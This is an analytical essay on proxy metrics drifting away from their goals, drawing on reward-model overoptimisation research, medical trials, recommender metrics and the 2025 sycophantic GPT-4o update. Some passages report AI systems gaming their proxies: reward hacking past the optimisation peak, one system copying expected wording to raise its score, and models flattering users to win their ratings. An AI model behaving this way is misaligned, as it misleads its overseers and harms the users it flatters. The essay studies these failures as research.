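The pooled slope turns negative only after month 80, 40 months late. A larger database doesn't help, because it makes the analyst more certain of the wrong answer. The slope over a 12-month window turns negative after month 46, only six months late. Shorter windows show the change even sooner but contain fewer audits.

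The table assumes that every month has the same number of users and the same average and spread of proxy values. In a growing product, average hours and average wellbeing might both rise for unrelated reasons, which would push the pooled slope even higher. Analysts can remove this effect by subtracting each month's averages before pooling the data.

Repeated tests produce false alarms. If the true correlation is zero and the designers test a fresh sample every month at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one sample in a year will show a significant negative correlation by luck. They could draw a second sample before acting on such a result, or test at the 1% level, which raises the number of audits needed to detect a correlation of −0.2 from 194 to about 290.

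*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends declaring an incident when a proxy rises while its link to quality weakens, even if the system still meets its acceptance threshold. It also warns against setting a new baseline for each release from that release's own selected outputs, because the baseline then moves with the system and may hide the change. Labels from independent experts give a fixed point of comparison.

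A fixed set of reference cases becomes outdated as tasks and users change, so the designers need both old and new cases. If auditors regrade an old case and give it a different score, either their standards or the goal has changed. The designers should find out which before they blame the product.

### Reward models past their peak

The best-known measurements of a goal falling while its proxy rises come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true goal. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the gold model's scores changed.

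Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the optimised one. The gold score's gain fitted these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early improvement and β sets the later decline, and both depend on the proxy and the method. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. A before-and-after comparison would therefore still show an improvement long after the peak, as it did when the assistant's users went from 10 to 15 hours.

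Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. This test makes the curve more convincing than one fitted only after all the data had been collected. They attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. The gold score did not peak noticeably earlier for a larger language model than for a smaller one.

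The experiment shows a reversal only as measured by another reward model, since no human judged the results. Gao and colleagues added that their language models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that are. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats of divergence (a nat is the natural unit of information) before the true objective began to fall. This threshold applies to those models and proxies, so designers shouldn't treat it as a general safety limit.

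More recent work makes the threshold depend on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

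√(min(log M, K)).

So once K exceeds about log M, optimising harder cannot add much unless designers first collect more comparisons. The benefit of extra comparisons grows very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, raises √log M by only 40%. The formula fitted the peak scores closely, though for the smallest proxy log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

This result shows where the improvement stops, but not why the goal then falls. The ideal proxy in the proof correctly predicts the average gold reward, given the comparisons, so optimising it harder would make the gain level off but never decline. The decline must come from errors in real proxies.

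*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of how the goal can change as a proxy is optimised. The goal could improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that overstates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly and does no harm. The same paper also reports a gap between proxy and goal without a reversal. A change to a prompt raised a system's score for matching the expected reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system had only copied the expected wording and found defects no more precisely than before.

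Designers therefore need audits at several levels of pressure, and the first should come early. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, overoptimisation can begin before training has gone through its data once. The survey adds that retraining the proxy on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation but helps less each time. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from 10 to 20.

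### Raising the proxy on purpose

Even a correct and current correlation can mislead designers about what to do. Suppose that users who choose to spend one more hour a week with the assistant have 3 points more wellbeing, because they have more work for it to do, but that each hour added by evening reminders lowers wellbeing by 2 points. Every audit of existing users would show a strong positive correlation. The designers could discover the harm by sending reminders to a random half of users. If that half uses the assistant for one more hour on average and ends up with 2 points less wellbeing than the other half, the reminders are harmful, whatever the correlation. If wellbeing has a standard deviation of 10 points, interviewing about 400 users in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

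Many survivors of heart attacks have premature heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. Some drugs suppress these beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after establishing that a drug could suppress their premature beats, so the treatment worked as measured by the proxy.

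The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because too many patients were dying. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. A doctor who saw only treated patients would have noticed fewer premature beats and could have blamed the deaths on the original heart attacks.

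In CAST, improving the proxy with these drugs made the outcome worse, even though premature beats still predicted death among untreated patients. This doesn't prove that having fewer premature beats is harmful, since the drugs may have killed patients in some other way, and the investigators could not identify the mechanism. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they continued with a third drug, moricizine. The finding comes from patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended it too readily to other kinds of heart disease.

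Technology companies run many randomised tests, so they can check a proxy against many interventions at once. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Google to find a quick substitute for a recommender's main metric, daily active users, which responds slowly and noisily to product changes. The paper defines a proxy's "directionality" as the agreement between its short-term movement and the main metric's long-term movement, measured by their correlation across experiments. In more than 300 experiments, the metrics that responded most readily to changes tended to have the worst directionality, so the team combined several metrics to get a good balance of responsiveness and directionality.

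They then tested the combined proxy on over 500 later experiments. When the long-term metric changed significantly, the proxy also did so 72% of the time, while the short-term value of the main metric did so about 40% of the time. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term metric. Zito and colleagues saw such reversals in other analyses, but in less than 1% of experiments.

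This is good evidence that a carefully built proxy can keep its direction for six months. However, a reversal counts only when both metrics change significantly, so finding none is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, if only 50 of the experiments had changed the long-term metric significantly, the true rate of reversal among such cases could still be about 6%. "Long-term" means the last week of a 30-day experiment. The main metric is also a measure of usage, so the result doesn't show that either metric moves with wellbeing.

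Zito and colleagues recommend keeping a holdback, a group of users who receive none of the features that the company launched because of the proxy. Features that each look harmless in their own short tests may do harm together, and only a comparison with the holdback would reveal this. They also refit the proxy every five to six months in case the effects of experiments have changed.

### User ratings and user wellbeing

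A randomised test can fail to show that a proxy has turned against its goal if the outcome it measures has the same flaw as the proxy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a launch, the company also tries a model on a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users who enjoyed the flattery would have raised both the training reward and these test results, so the test could not be an independent check.

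According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, some experts had raised concerns about how the model communicated, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because its test results were positive. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The test results did not match what OpenAI wanted from the model, but showing a reversal would require evidence that users were worse off with the version they rated more highly.

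Experiments since then have come closer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has as its main finding the effect in its title, which the researchers observed over time. In another of their studies, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

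Together, these results suggest a reversal between styles of AI system, because people most often choose the style that makes human company less rewarding. But rewarding human company is only one part of wellbeing, and people chose after a short conversation. The researchers also measured the choice and the effect in separate studies, so the results don't establish that sycophancy does the most harm to the people most attracted to it.

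*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) provides evidence only of a gap between the proxy and its goal, not of a negative correlation. On a five-point scale, participants gave an objective AI system 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also rated the ordinary baseline system above the objective one, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic systems. Training on such ratings would probably make a system less objective, but respect ratings cannot show whether the conversation helped the person.

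*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' ratings of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that might have disempowered them, for example by distorting their view of reality. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers could not know how the same users would have rated a different response. People who want strong reassurance may also give more positive ratings in general. The ratings may have turned against users' wellbeing, but it would take an experiment to establish that.

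An experiment could randomly assign people to assistants trained with no weight, some weight or a lot of weight on user ratings, then measure ratings and wellbeing after several months. Wellbeing that rose more slowly than ratings from one version to the next would indicate a gap, while wellbeing that fell as ratings rose would indicate a reversal, and the three levels would show roughly where it began. Some measures of wellbeing, such as hours of sleep or time spent with friends, should not depend on the user's opinion, because people who have grown used to flattery may also describe themselves as better off.

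## Fixed target or penalty on extremes: which rule does better, and when

Holding users of the hypothetical assistant at 10 hours a week reduces their wellbeing more as the best amount moves further from 10. One response is to drop the target and have the assistant act only when people's hours become extreme. This rests on the conjecture that penalising extremes works better than pursuing a fixed target when the goal moves slowly and a fixed proxy may become negatively correlated with it. Nobody appears to have published the conjecture in this form. Manheim and Garrabrant's warning about extreme interventions is about how far to push, not whether to aim at a number.

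Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI systems goals like those of living things. Living things keep their temperature, food and company within tolerable ranges, and too much of any of these is as dangerous as too little. A system with a target of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop, whereas a maximiser would keep making them for ever.

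But the formula he suggests uses a fixed target. It gives each objective a setpoint and subtracts the squared distance from it, so the system always gains by moving closer. He writes of a "target range (or setpoint)" as if the two were the same. His arguments favour either one over maximising but don't establish which of the two is better. He expects setpoints to change and wants the system to accept new ones without resisting or causing the change, but he lists the details of this among the open problems.

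### Three rules for weekly hours

The following comparison of three rules is an original calculation with invented numbers, not a published result.

- **No limit:** users choose their own hours.
- **Fixed target:** the assistant holds everyone at 10 hours.
- **Band:** the assistant ignores anyone between 5 and 15 hours and brings everyone else back to the nearer edge.

Let x be a user's weekly hours minus 10, and let θ be the best number of hours for that user minus 10. The user's loss is (x − θ)², the number of points by which wellbeing falls short of 100. Suppose x and θ both average zero across users, so the peak has moved above 10 hours for some users and below 10 for others.

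Under the fixed target, x is always zero, so the average loss is the variance of θ. With no limit, the average loss is

Var(x) + Var(θ) − 2Cov(x, θ).

Subtracting one from the other shows that leaving users alone is better exactly when

Cov(x, θ)/Var(x) > 1/2.

The left-hand side is the slope of the best straight line for predicting θ from x. If people who use the assistant for an hour more than others have a best amount that is, on average, more than half an hour higher, the designers should not try to change how much people use it.

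Let θ have a standard deviation of 2 hours, so the target loses 4 points on average. If users notice their needs changing and adjust, x might equal θ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The slope is then 4/5, and freedom loses only 1 point. If hours are unrelated to needs and have a variance of 1, the slope is zero and freedom loses 5 points.

Freedom can do worse than the target even when hours correlate well with needs, because the slope also depends on how widely each varies. The slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of θ, divided by that of x. With a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2 hours for both, freedom loses 3.2 points and beats the target. If the correlation stays at 0.6 but the standard deviation of hours is 3, the slope drops to 0.4 and freedom loses 5.8 points, because these users move in the right direction but too far.

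Instead of allowing full freedom or imposing a rigid target, the assistant could pull each user part of the way towards 10, leaving a fraction k of their deviation. The best k equals the slope. With a slope of 0.8, the assistant would move someone at 15 hours to 14, and the average loss would be 0.8, slightly less than under full freedom. Full freedom corresponds to k = 1 and the rigid target to k = 0, and whichever is closer to the best k does better, which is why the threshold is 1/2.

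#### Estimating the slope

Nobody can observe θ, but designers can estimate the slope with randomised reminders. In the example, one added hour changes a user's wellbeing by −2(x − θ) − 1 points. Among users already at 15 hours, the average change would be −3 points if the slope is 0.8, −6 if it is 0.5 and −11 if it is zero. So if the benefit falls steeply from light to heavy users, heavy users are mostly exceeding their own needs.

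This works only if the designers know how sharply wellbeing falls on either side of the peak. If they don't, they can estimate this by comparing reminders that add one hour with reminders that add two, because the loss from curvature grows with the square of the number of hours added.

### What drift contributes

Drift alone never makes freedom better than the target. If users' hours are unrelated to their needs, freedom's loss exceeds the target's by Var(x), the variance in hours, however widely the peaks vary. For example, when Var(x) is 1 and the peaks have a standard deviation of 2, the target loses 4 and freedom loses 5. With a standard deviation of 10, the target loses 100 and freedom loses 101.

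Drift helps when users follow their needs even partly. Suppose that x = kθ + noise, where k is now the share of the needed adjustment that users make. The target loses Var(θ) and freedom loses (1 − k)²Var(θ) plus the variance of the noise. So freedom wins when

noise variance < k(2 − k)·Var(θ).

Users who make only 30% of the adjustment, with noise of 2 hours, do worse than the fixed target when the standard deviation of the peaks is below about 2.8 hours, and better when it is above that. If each user's peak starts at 10 and moves half an hour up or down every month, the standard deviation passes 2.8 hours after about 31 months. A team that compared the two rules in the first year would correctly choose the target, but it would be using the wrong rule by the end of the third year unless it repeated the comparison.

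By the same condition, the conjecture fails at every level of drift if k is negative, meaning that people use the assistant more as their best amount falls. For example, someone lonely might turn to it when they would do better to go out. Leaving people free then does worse than the fixed target, and the gap widens as the peaks spread. Hours are likely to become negatively correlated with wellbeing in such cases, so a reversed correlation is not in itself a reason to leave people alone.

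A target also doesn't have to be fixed. If all users share the same peak, the monthly surveys described earlier keep the average loss to about 1.1 points. That is nearly as good as the 1 point lost by users who follow their needs well, and it doesn't require users to follow their needs.

### Rare extremes and the band

Now suppose that 5% of users jump to an extreme 30 hours a week for reasons unrelated to their needs. At that level they lose an average of 404 points each, which takes their wellbeing far below zero, as the formula allows. The target holds these users at 10 hours too, so their average loss is still 4 points. The band brings them back to 15 hours, where their average loss is 29.

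| Users' hours | No limit | Band, 5 to 15 hours | Fixed target, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the peak, no jumps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Unrelated to the peak, no jumps | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Follow the peak, 5% jump to 30 hours | 21.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Unrelated to the peak, 5% jump to 30 hours | 25.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

The conjecture is true in the third row. Most users there know something about their own needs that the designers don't, and a few are badly mistaken. The band makes use of what most users know and limits the damage to the few who are mistaken. In the fourth row it still limits the damage, but users have no such knowledge, so the fixed target does better.

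When the other users follow their needs, setting no limit does worse than the fixed target once more than about 1 user in 134 jumps. The band does better than the target until about 11% of users jump.

In the third row, any band narrower than about 7.5 hours on either side beats the target, so the width doesn't have to be exact. The best band has about 2.5 hours on either side and loses 1.5 points. The loss also depends on where the assistant returns people who leave the band. Returning them to 10 hours instead of 15 would cut the original band's loss from 2.4 to 1.6, because a week of 30 hours gives no information about the user's needs, which makes 15 no better a guess than 10.

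This assumes that extreme users are mistaken. Some might have a disability that makes 30 hours of help the right amount. Each of them would lose 225 points under the band and 400 under the target. The band still does better on average than no limit unless more than about five-eighths of the people at 30 hours need that much help. But the losses fall on the people who depend on the assistant most, which the average doesn't show.

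A band is also fixed, so the peak can drift out of it. Suppose everyone's peak rises by 0.1 hours a month and users follow it with noise of 1 hour. When the peak reaches 14 hours, the target loses 16 points, the band 0.8 and freedom 1. When it reaches 18, the band holds nearly everyone at 15 and loses 9, against 64 for the target and 1 for freedom. From then on, the band acts as a fixed target at its upper edge. Designers still have to review the band, but less often than a fixed target.

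#### When correcting people does harm

The calculation assumes that corrections are exact and have no side effects, but reminders annoy people and limits interrupt their work. Pihlakas raises the related problem that an agent keeping food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment would spend its time running between the two.

The target corrects practically every user, while the band in the third row of the table corrects only about 7% of them. If each correction harms the user, the band can do better even when hours are unrelated to needs. In the fourth row, it does better once the harm exceeds about 2.3 points per correction. A band might therefore do better either because people left alone follow their own needs or because correcting them is itself harmful.

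### Two objectives that only look like a band

A designer who wants to penalise extremes might take the proxy P, here weekly hours, and subtract a penalty that grows with its square. The assistant then maximises P − λP², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. But this expression can be rewritten as

1/(4λ) − λ(P − 1/(2λ))²,

which is highest when P = 1/(2λ). The penalty has produced a fixed target. With λ = 0.05 the target is 10 hours, and with λ = 0.025 it is 20 hours, where a user whose best amount is 10 has a wellbeing of zero. Someone who chose λ because it looked like a reasonable strength for a penalty would have chosen a number of hours without knowing it. All the weaknesses of a fixed target under drift apply here too.

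The other mistake is to keep maximising the proxy inside a band. An assistant that maximises hours up to a limit of 15 will move everyone to 15. If the peaks still average 10 hours, with a standard deviation of 2, the average loss is 29 points, more than seven times the loss from the fixed target. Reversing the proxy would move everyone to 5 hours instead, with the same average loss.

A soft limit can be even worse. Suppose the designers keep the reward for hours and subtract λ(P − 15)² only above 15 hours. Each further hour still earns a full point of reward, so the assistant continues until the penalty is growing by one point per hour, which happens at 15 + 1/(2λ) hours. With λ = 0.05, that is 25 hours. A penalty ten times as strong lowers this to 16.

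The band in the table works only because the assistant gains nothing by changing people's hours of use within the range of 5 to 15. Removing the proxy from the objective inside the band may not be enough to ensure this. For example, if the assistant also earns advertising income that rises with use, it still has the same reason to move people up to 15 hours.

### A test on language models

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) compared several such rules in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line in everyday conversations. It received one reward for matching the wording of the line a person had actually written and another for matching that line's intent, such as asking or informing. The true score was an average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity, so no person judged the results.

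When Moskovitz and colleagues maximised either of two rewards alone, the true score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the turning point the "proxy point". Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the turning points found separately, and training towards that pair gave better results.

They then tried five rules:

- maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model;
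- minimise the squared distance from the proxy points;
- stay as close as possible to the original model, with each reward at or above its proxy point;
- maximise the rewards, with neither above its proxy point;
- stay as close as possible to the original model, with each reward exactly at its proxy point.

The last rule, an exact target, had the best true score at the end of training, slightly ahead of the floor. Under the floor, the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, which Moskovitz and colleagues think may explain the difference. The cap did worse than both, which they attribute to unstable training. The squared distance also did worse than the exact target, although both aim at the same values. The ranking therefore depends on how easily a training method can carry out each rule as well as on what the rule requires.

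These results favour a fixed target, but the conditions suited one because the true score peaked at the same place throughout and the researchers could measure where. Even so, when they set the targets 10% too low, the true score rose faster at first but levelled off lower, and when they set them 10% too high, training pushed the rewards beyond the useful range. Drift would cause errors of this kind, and in a product nobody would know how large they were.

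The experiment did not test a band, because none of the five rules left a reward free between two limits. Moskovitz and colleagues did consider whether to hold a reward at its proxy point or ignore it until it crosses a limit. They noted that a reward they had stopped optimising might keep rising because the model was still optimising the other reward. The same would happen to hours inside a band if the assistant pursued another goal that more hours would help it reach.

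They also tried a search procedure that checked the true score during a single training run and adjusted both targets accordingly. It performed well and used much less computation than finding the proxy points through separate runs. They caution that few pairs of targets were possible, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good one. Like all their methods, the search also needs some access to the true score. With that access, a designer who faces drift can move the target as the peak in the true score moves, instead of choosing between an outdated target and a band.

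### Blood glucose: a narrow range against a wide one

Large randomised trials in medicine have tested a similar choice. Critically ill people often have high blood glucose, even if they have never had diabetes. Doctors can use insulin to keep it in a narrow, near-normal range, or they can treat it only when it gets very high. Before 2001, according to Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1*, observational studies had linked high glucose to infection, organ failure and death, but there was little evidence from controlled trials in intensive care that lowering it would help.

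In *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients*, Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 1,548 adults on ventilators in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, to two groups. The first group received enough insulin to keep glucose between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre. The second received insulin only when glucose exceeded 215, and doctors then kept glucose between 180 and 200. In intensive care, 35 of 765 patients in the first group died (4.6%), compared with 63 of 783 in the second (8.0%). Nearly all of the benefit was among patients who stayed for more than five days.

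*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR investigators, 2009) reports the opposite result from a trial about four times as large, run in many hospitals. The trial compared a range of 81 to 108 mg/dl with a rule that kept glucose at 180 or below. Within 90 days, 829 patients in the narrow group had died (27.5%), compared with 751 in the other group (24.9%), or about one extra death for every 38 patients in the narrow group.

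Another trial, ACCORD, followed 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who were at high risk of heart disease. It compared a target below 6.0% with a range of 7.0% to 7.9% for glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months (ACCORD Study Group, 2008, *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*). The investigators stopped treating to the lower target after an average of 3.5 years because 257 people in that group had died, compared with 203 in the other. The lower-target group had slightly fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined (352 against 371), but the difference could easily be chance.

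The most recent of the four, TGC-Fast, was designed to help explain why the trials in intensive care disagreed. Its protocol, *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, gives two possible reasons. Patients in the early Leuven trials received intravenous feeding, which raises glucose, from the start, while those in the later multicentre trial did not. Critics had also questioned whether the multicentre trial's method of controlling glucose was reliable. TGC-Fast therefore withheld intravenous feeding for a week in both groups and used tested software to set the insulin dose in the group with the narrow glucose target.

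Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023) reported results for 9,230 patients in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*. Both groups needed intensive care for about the same time, and 10.5% of patients died within 90 days under tight control, compared with 10.1% under the liberal rule. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so a benefit as large as the 3.4 points in Leuven is very unlikely under these conditions.

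| Trial | Narrow rule | Wider rule | Deaths, narrow | Deaths, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2001 | 80–110 mg/dl | Insulin only above 215 mg/dl, then 180–200 | 4.6% in intensive care | 8.0% in intensive care |
| ACCORD, 2008 | Glycated haemoglobin below 6.0% | 7.0–7.9% | 5.0% over 3.5 years | 4.0% over 3.5 years |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 81–108 mg/dl | 180 mg/dl or less | 27.5% at 90 days | 24.9% at 90 days |
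| TGC-Fast, 2023 | 80–110 mg/dl | Insulin only above 215 mg/dl, then 180–215 | 10.5% at 90 days | 10.1% at 90 days |

#### What the trials say about drift

In every trial, the narrow range was also the lower one, so the results don't separate the effect of controlling glucose tightly from the effect of keeping it low. If holding glucose near 95 killed more people than letting it vary up to 180, the reason may be that 95 was the wrong target, and holding it at 140 might have done as well as the wider rule. A clean comparison would put the target in the middle of the band, which none of these trials did. ACCORD hardly tested a band at all, since doctors in both groups treated patients towards a set level.

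The trials do give some evidence about the harm that correction can cause. Insulin can push glucose too low, which can injure the brain or kill. In NICE-SUGAR, 6.8% of the narrow-target group had severe hypoglycaemia (40 mg/dl or less), compared with 0.5% of the other group. In TGC-Fast the figures were 1.0% and 0.7%, without the extra deaths seen in NICE-SUGAR. This fits the idea that the harm in NICE-SUGAR came from controlling glucose badly, though differences in patients and treatment could also explain it. However, *Nutrition Support and Tight Glucose Control in Critically Ill Children* reports that trials in children still had more hypoglycaemia under tight control, even with continuous monitoring and computer guidance.

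The trials provide very little evidence on the other condition, whether people left alone follow their own needs. The body regulates glucose by itself, much as a user might adjust their own hours. In the liberal group of TGC-Fast, the median morning glucose was 140 mg/dl, far below the level at which doctors would step in, so most patients stayed inside the limit with little or no insulin. But no trial measured the best glucose level for each patient from day to day, so nobody knows whether glucose moved towards it.

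The clearest sign of drift is that the conditions of care changed. Researchers from the same hospital led the 2001 trial and TGC-Fast and used the same narrow glucose range, which cut deaths sharply in the first trial but made no detectable difference in the second. Between the trials, hospitals had stopped feeding patients intravenously from the first day. UZ Leuven's *First week without IV feed on intensive care* (2023) concludes that there seems to be less need to adjust glucose without early intravenous feeding, and *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction* notes that patients in TGC-Fast had less elevated glucose to begin with. A hospital that adopted 80 to 110 mg/dl in 2001 and never reviewed it would by 2023 have been constantly correcting patients' glucose for no measurable gain in survival. Current guidelines, according to the same review, recommend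 140 to 180 mg/dl.

This is how a fixed target goes out of date, but that doesn't mean the hospital should have used the wider rule from the start. The wider rule had a higher death rate than the narrow target under the feeding practice of 2001, and only matched it under the practice of 2023. NICE-SUGAR is the only intensive care trial in which the wider rule did better, and its narrow-target group had nearly 14 times as many cases of severe hypoglycaemia.

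## Maximising expected value when the goal is uncertain

Designers who know that a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal can reverse the proxy instead of adding a special rule about extremes. If more weekly hours with the hypothetical assistant go with lower wellbeing, the assistant should reduce hours. This objection to penalising extremes holds as long as the designers know the sign of the relationship and the sign stays the same.

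The correlation between a proxy and the true objective rarely has the same sign everywhere. After the peak in wellbeing moved from 10 hours to 14, the outdated proxy was negatively correlated with wellbeing only between 10 and 14 hours. An assistant that minimised this proxy would move someone at 11 hours up towards 14, which helps. But the proxy keeps falling beyond 14, so the assistant would continue to 20 hours, where wellbeing is 64, and then to 24, where it is zero. It would also move a user at 8 hours down towards zero hours.

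The designers also need the sign of the effect, which a correlation among existing users doesn't establish.

Caution therefore matters only where the sign of the proxy's correlation with the true objective is unknown, changes over time or differs between regions. On a rival view, designers need no separate rule even in these cases, and should instead list the goals that might be the true one, give each a probability and maximise the probability-weighted average.

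### When the sign is unknown

Let P be how far the assistant pushes the proxy up, with a negative P meaning that it pushes the proxy down. Suppose that each unit of push adds one unit to the goal with probability p and otherwise takes one away. The expected value is

pP − (1 − p)P = (2p − 1)P.

The expected value is a straight line in P, so the best choice is always an extreme. If the assistant can push by at most 10 in either direction and p is 0.51, it should push by the full 10, which gives an expected gain of 0.2 with a 49% chance of losing 10. If p is 0.49, it should push by the full 10 in the other direction.

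Now suppose that pushing also costs cP², perhaps because larger changes disrupt people's weeks more. The best push is then

P = (2p − 1)/(2c).

With c = 0.05, the formula gives 10 when p = 1, 5 when p = 0.75, 2 when p = 0.6 and 0 when p = 0.5. When p is below one half, the result is negative, so the formula reverses the proxy without a separate rule. Uncertainty and curvature together keep the target moderate. The quadratic penalty on hours discussed earlier also sets a target, but here the target changes with p, and c represents a real cost instead of a chosen penalty strength.

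The same formula can be used to calculate the value of learning the sign. With the best push, the expected value is (2p − 1)²/(4c), which is only 0.2 at p = 0.6. Designers who knew the sign could push by 10 in the right direction and gain 5, whichever sign it was. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time would raise the expected value to about 1.9. Sending reminders to a random half of users is a test of this kind, so running it first would be worth far more than choosing the best push without it.

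### Doubt that calls for caution and doubt that doesn't

Central banks face a similar problem when they don't know how strongly a change in interest rates will affect the economy. The Banque de France illustrates the usual intuition by quoting Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve: "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose." The economist William Brainard gave it a theoretical basis in 1967. In *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, Reinhart (2003) writes that a bank that is unsure how much a change in its instrument will affect spending should change it less than it otherwise would.

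In the assistant's case, suppose users are g hours short of their best amount and each unit of reminders adds b hours, where b has mean β and variance v. The expected loss is the average of (g − bP)², and the best number of reminders is

P = gβ/(β² + v).

If users are 4 hours short and β is 1, the assistant should send 4 units when the effect is certain and 2 when v is 1. An unknown sign is an extreme case of this uncertainty. If b is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, the best dose is (2p − 1) times the full one. At p = 0.6, that is a fifth of the full dose, the same proportion as before.

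Doubt about where the peak lies has no such effect. If the best number of hours averages 10 with variance v, the expected wellbeing at h hours is

100 − (h − 10)² − v.

The last term doesn't depend on h, so 10 hours remains the best choice however large v is. An assistant that maximises expected value with this curve, and has no information about individual users, will behave exactly like one with a fixed target of 10 hours. The best choice changes if the curve is lopsided, and is below 10 when too many hours do more harm than too few.

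Some kinds of uncertainty call for stronger action. Reinhart notes that much work since 1967 has shown that acting less is not always the right response to uncertainty. For example, excess dependence on an assistant might reinforce itself, so that whatever remains this month is multiplied by an unknown factor next month. If the factor averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared excess next month is 25% higher than if the factor were certain, which is a reason to remove more of the excess now.

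### Armstrong's argument for averaging over goals

Stuart Armstrong defended the expected-value approach in a series of posts between 2018 and 2021. The simplest case, from October 2019, concerns an agent that knows only the proxy. Suppose the agent thinks that, in every state, the goal is as likely to exceed the proxy by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. The expected value of the goal then equals the proxy, so the agent should maximise the proxy as if it were the goal. Armstrong later argued in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that it is logically possible for the goal to exceed the proxy, since some goals rise faster than their proxies.

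Knowing Goodhart's law breaks this symmetry. An agent that expects maximising the proxy to lead to a bad outcome should add its estimate of the error to the proxy and maximise the sum. Commenters doubted that this helps much. One pointed out that if the errors of different policies are unrelated, the agent will switch to another policy with almost as high a proxy value and no known fault. Another asked how an agent that knows only the proxy could estimate the error.

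In December 2019 Armstrong gave the example of a robot that can move between three squares in a row. There are two possible reward functions. The first gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the second gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns the first a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%, and it cannot learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which seems to grossly neglect the second reward.

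Armstrong replies that someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed to this policy beforehand. Before anyone knew which function would turn out slightly more probable, each was equally likely to be the one pursued exclusively. Alternating between the squares would have wasted turns in the middle. So if people find total commitment to a slightly more probable goal alarming, it must be because of something they know about their own goals that this example leaves out.

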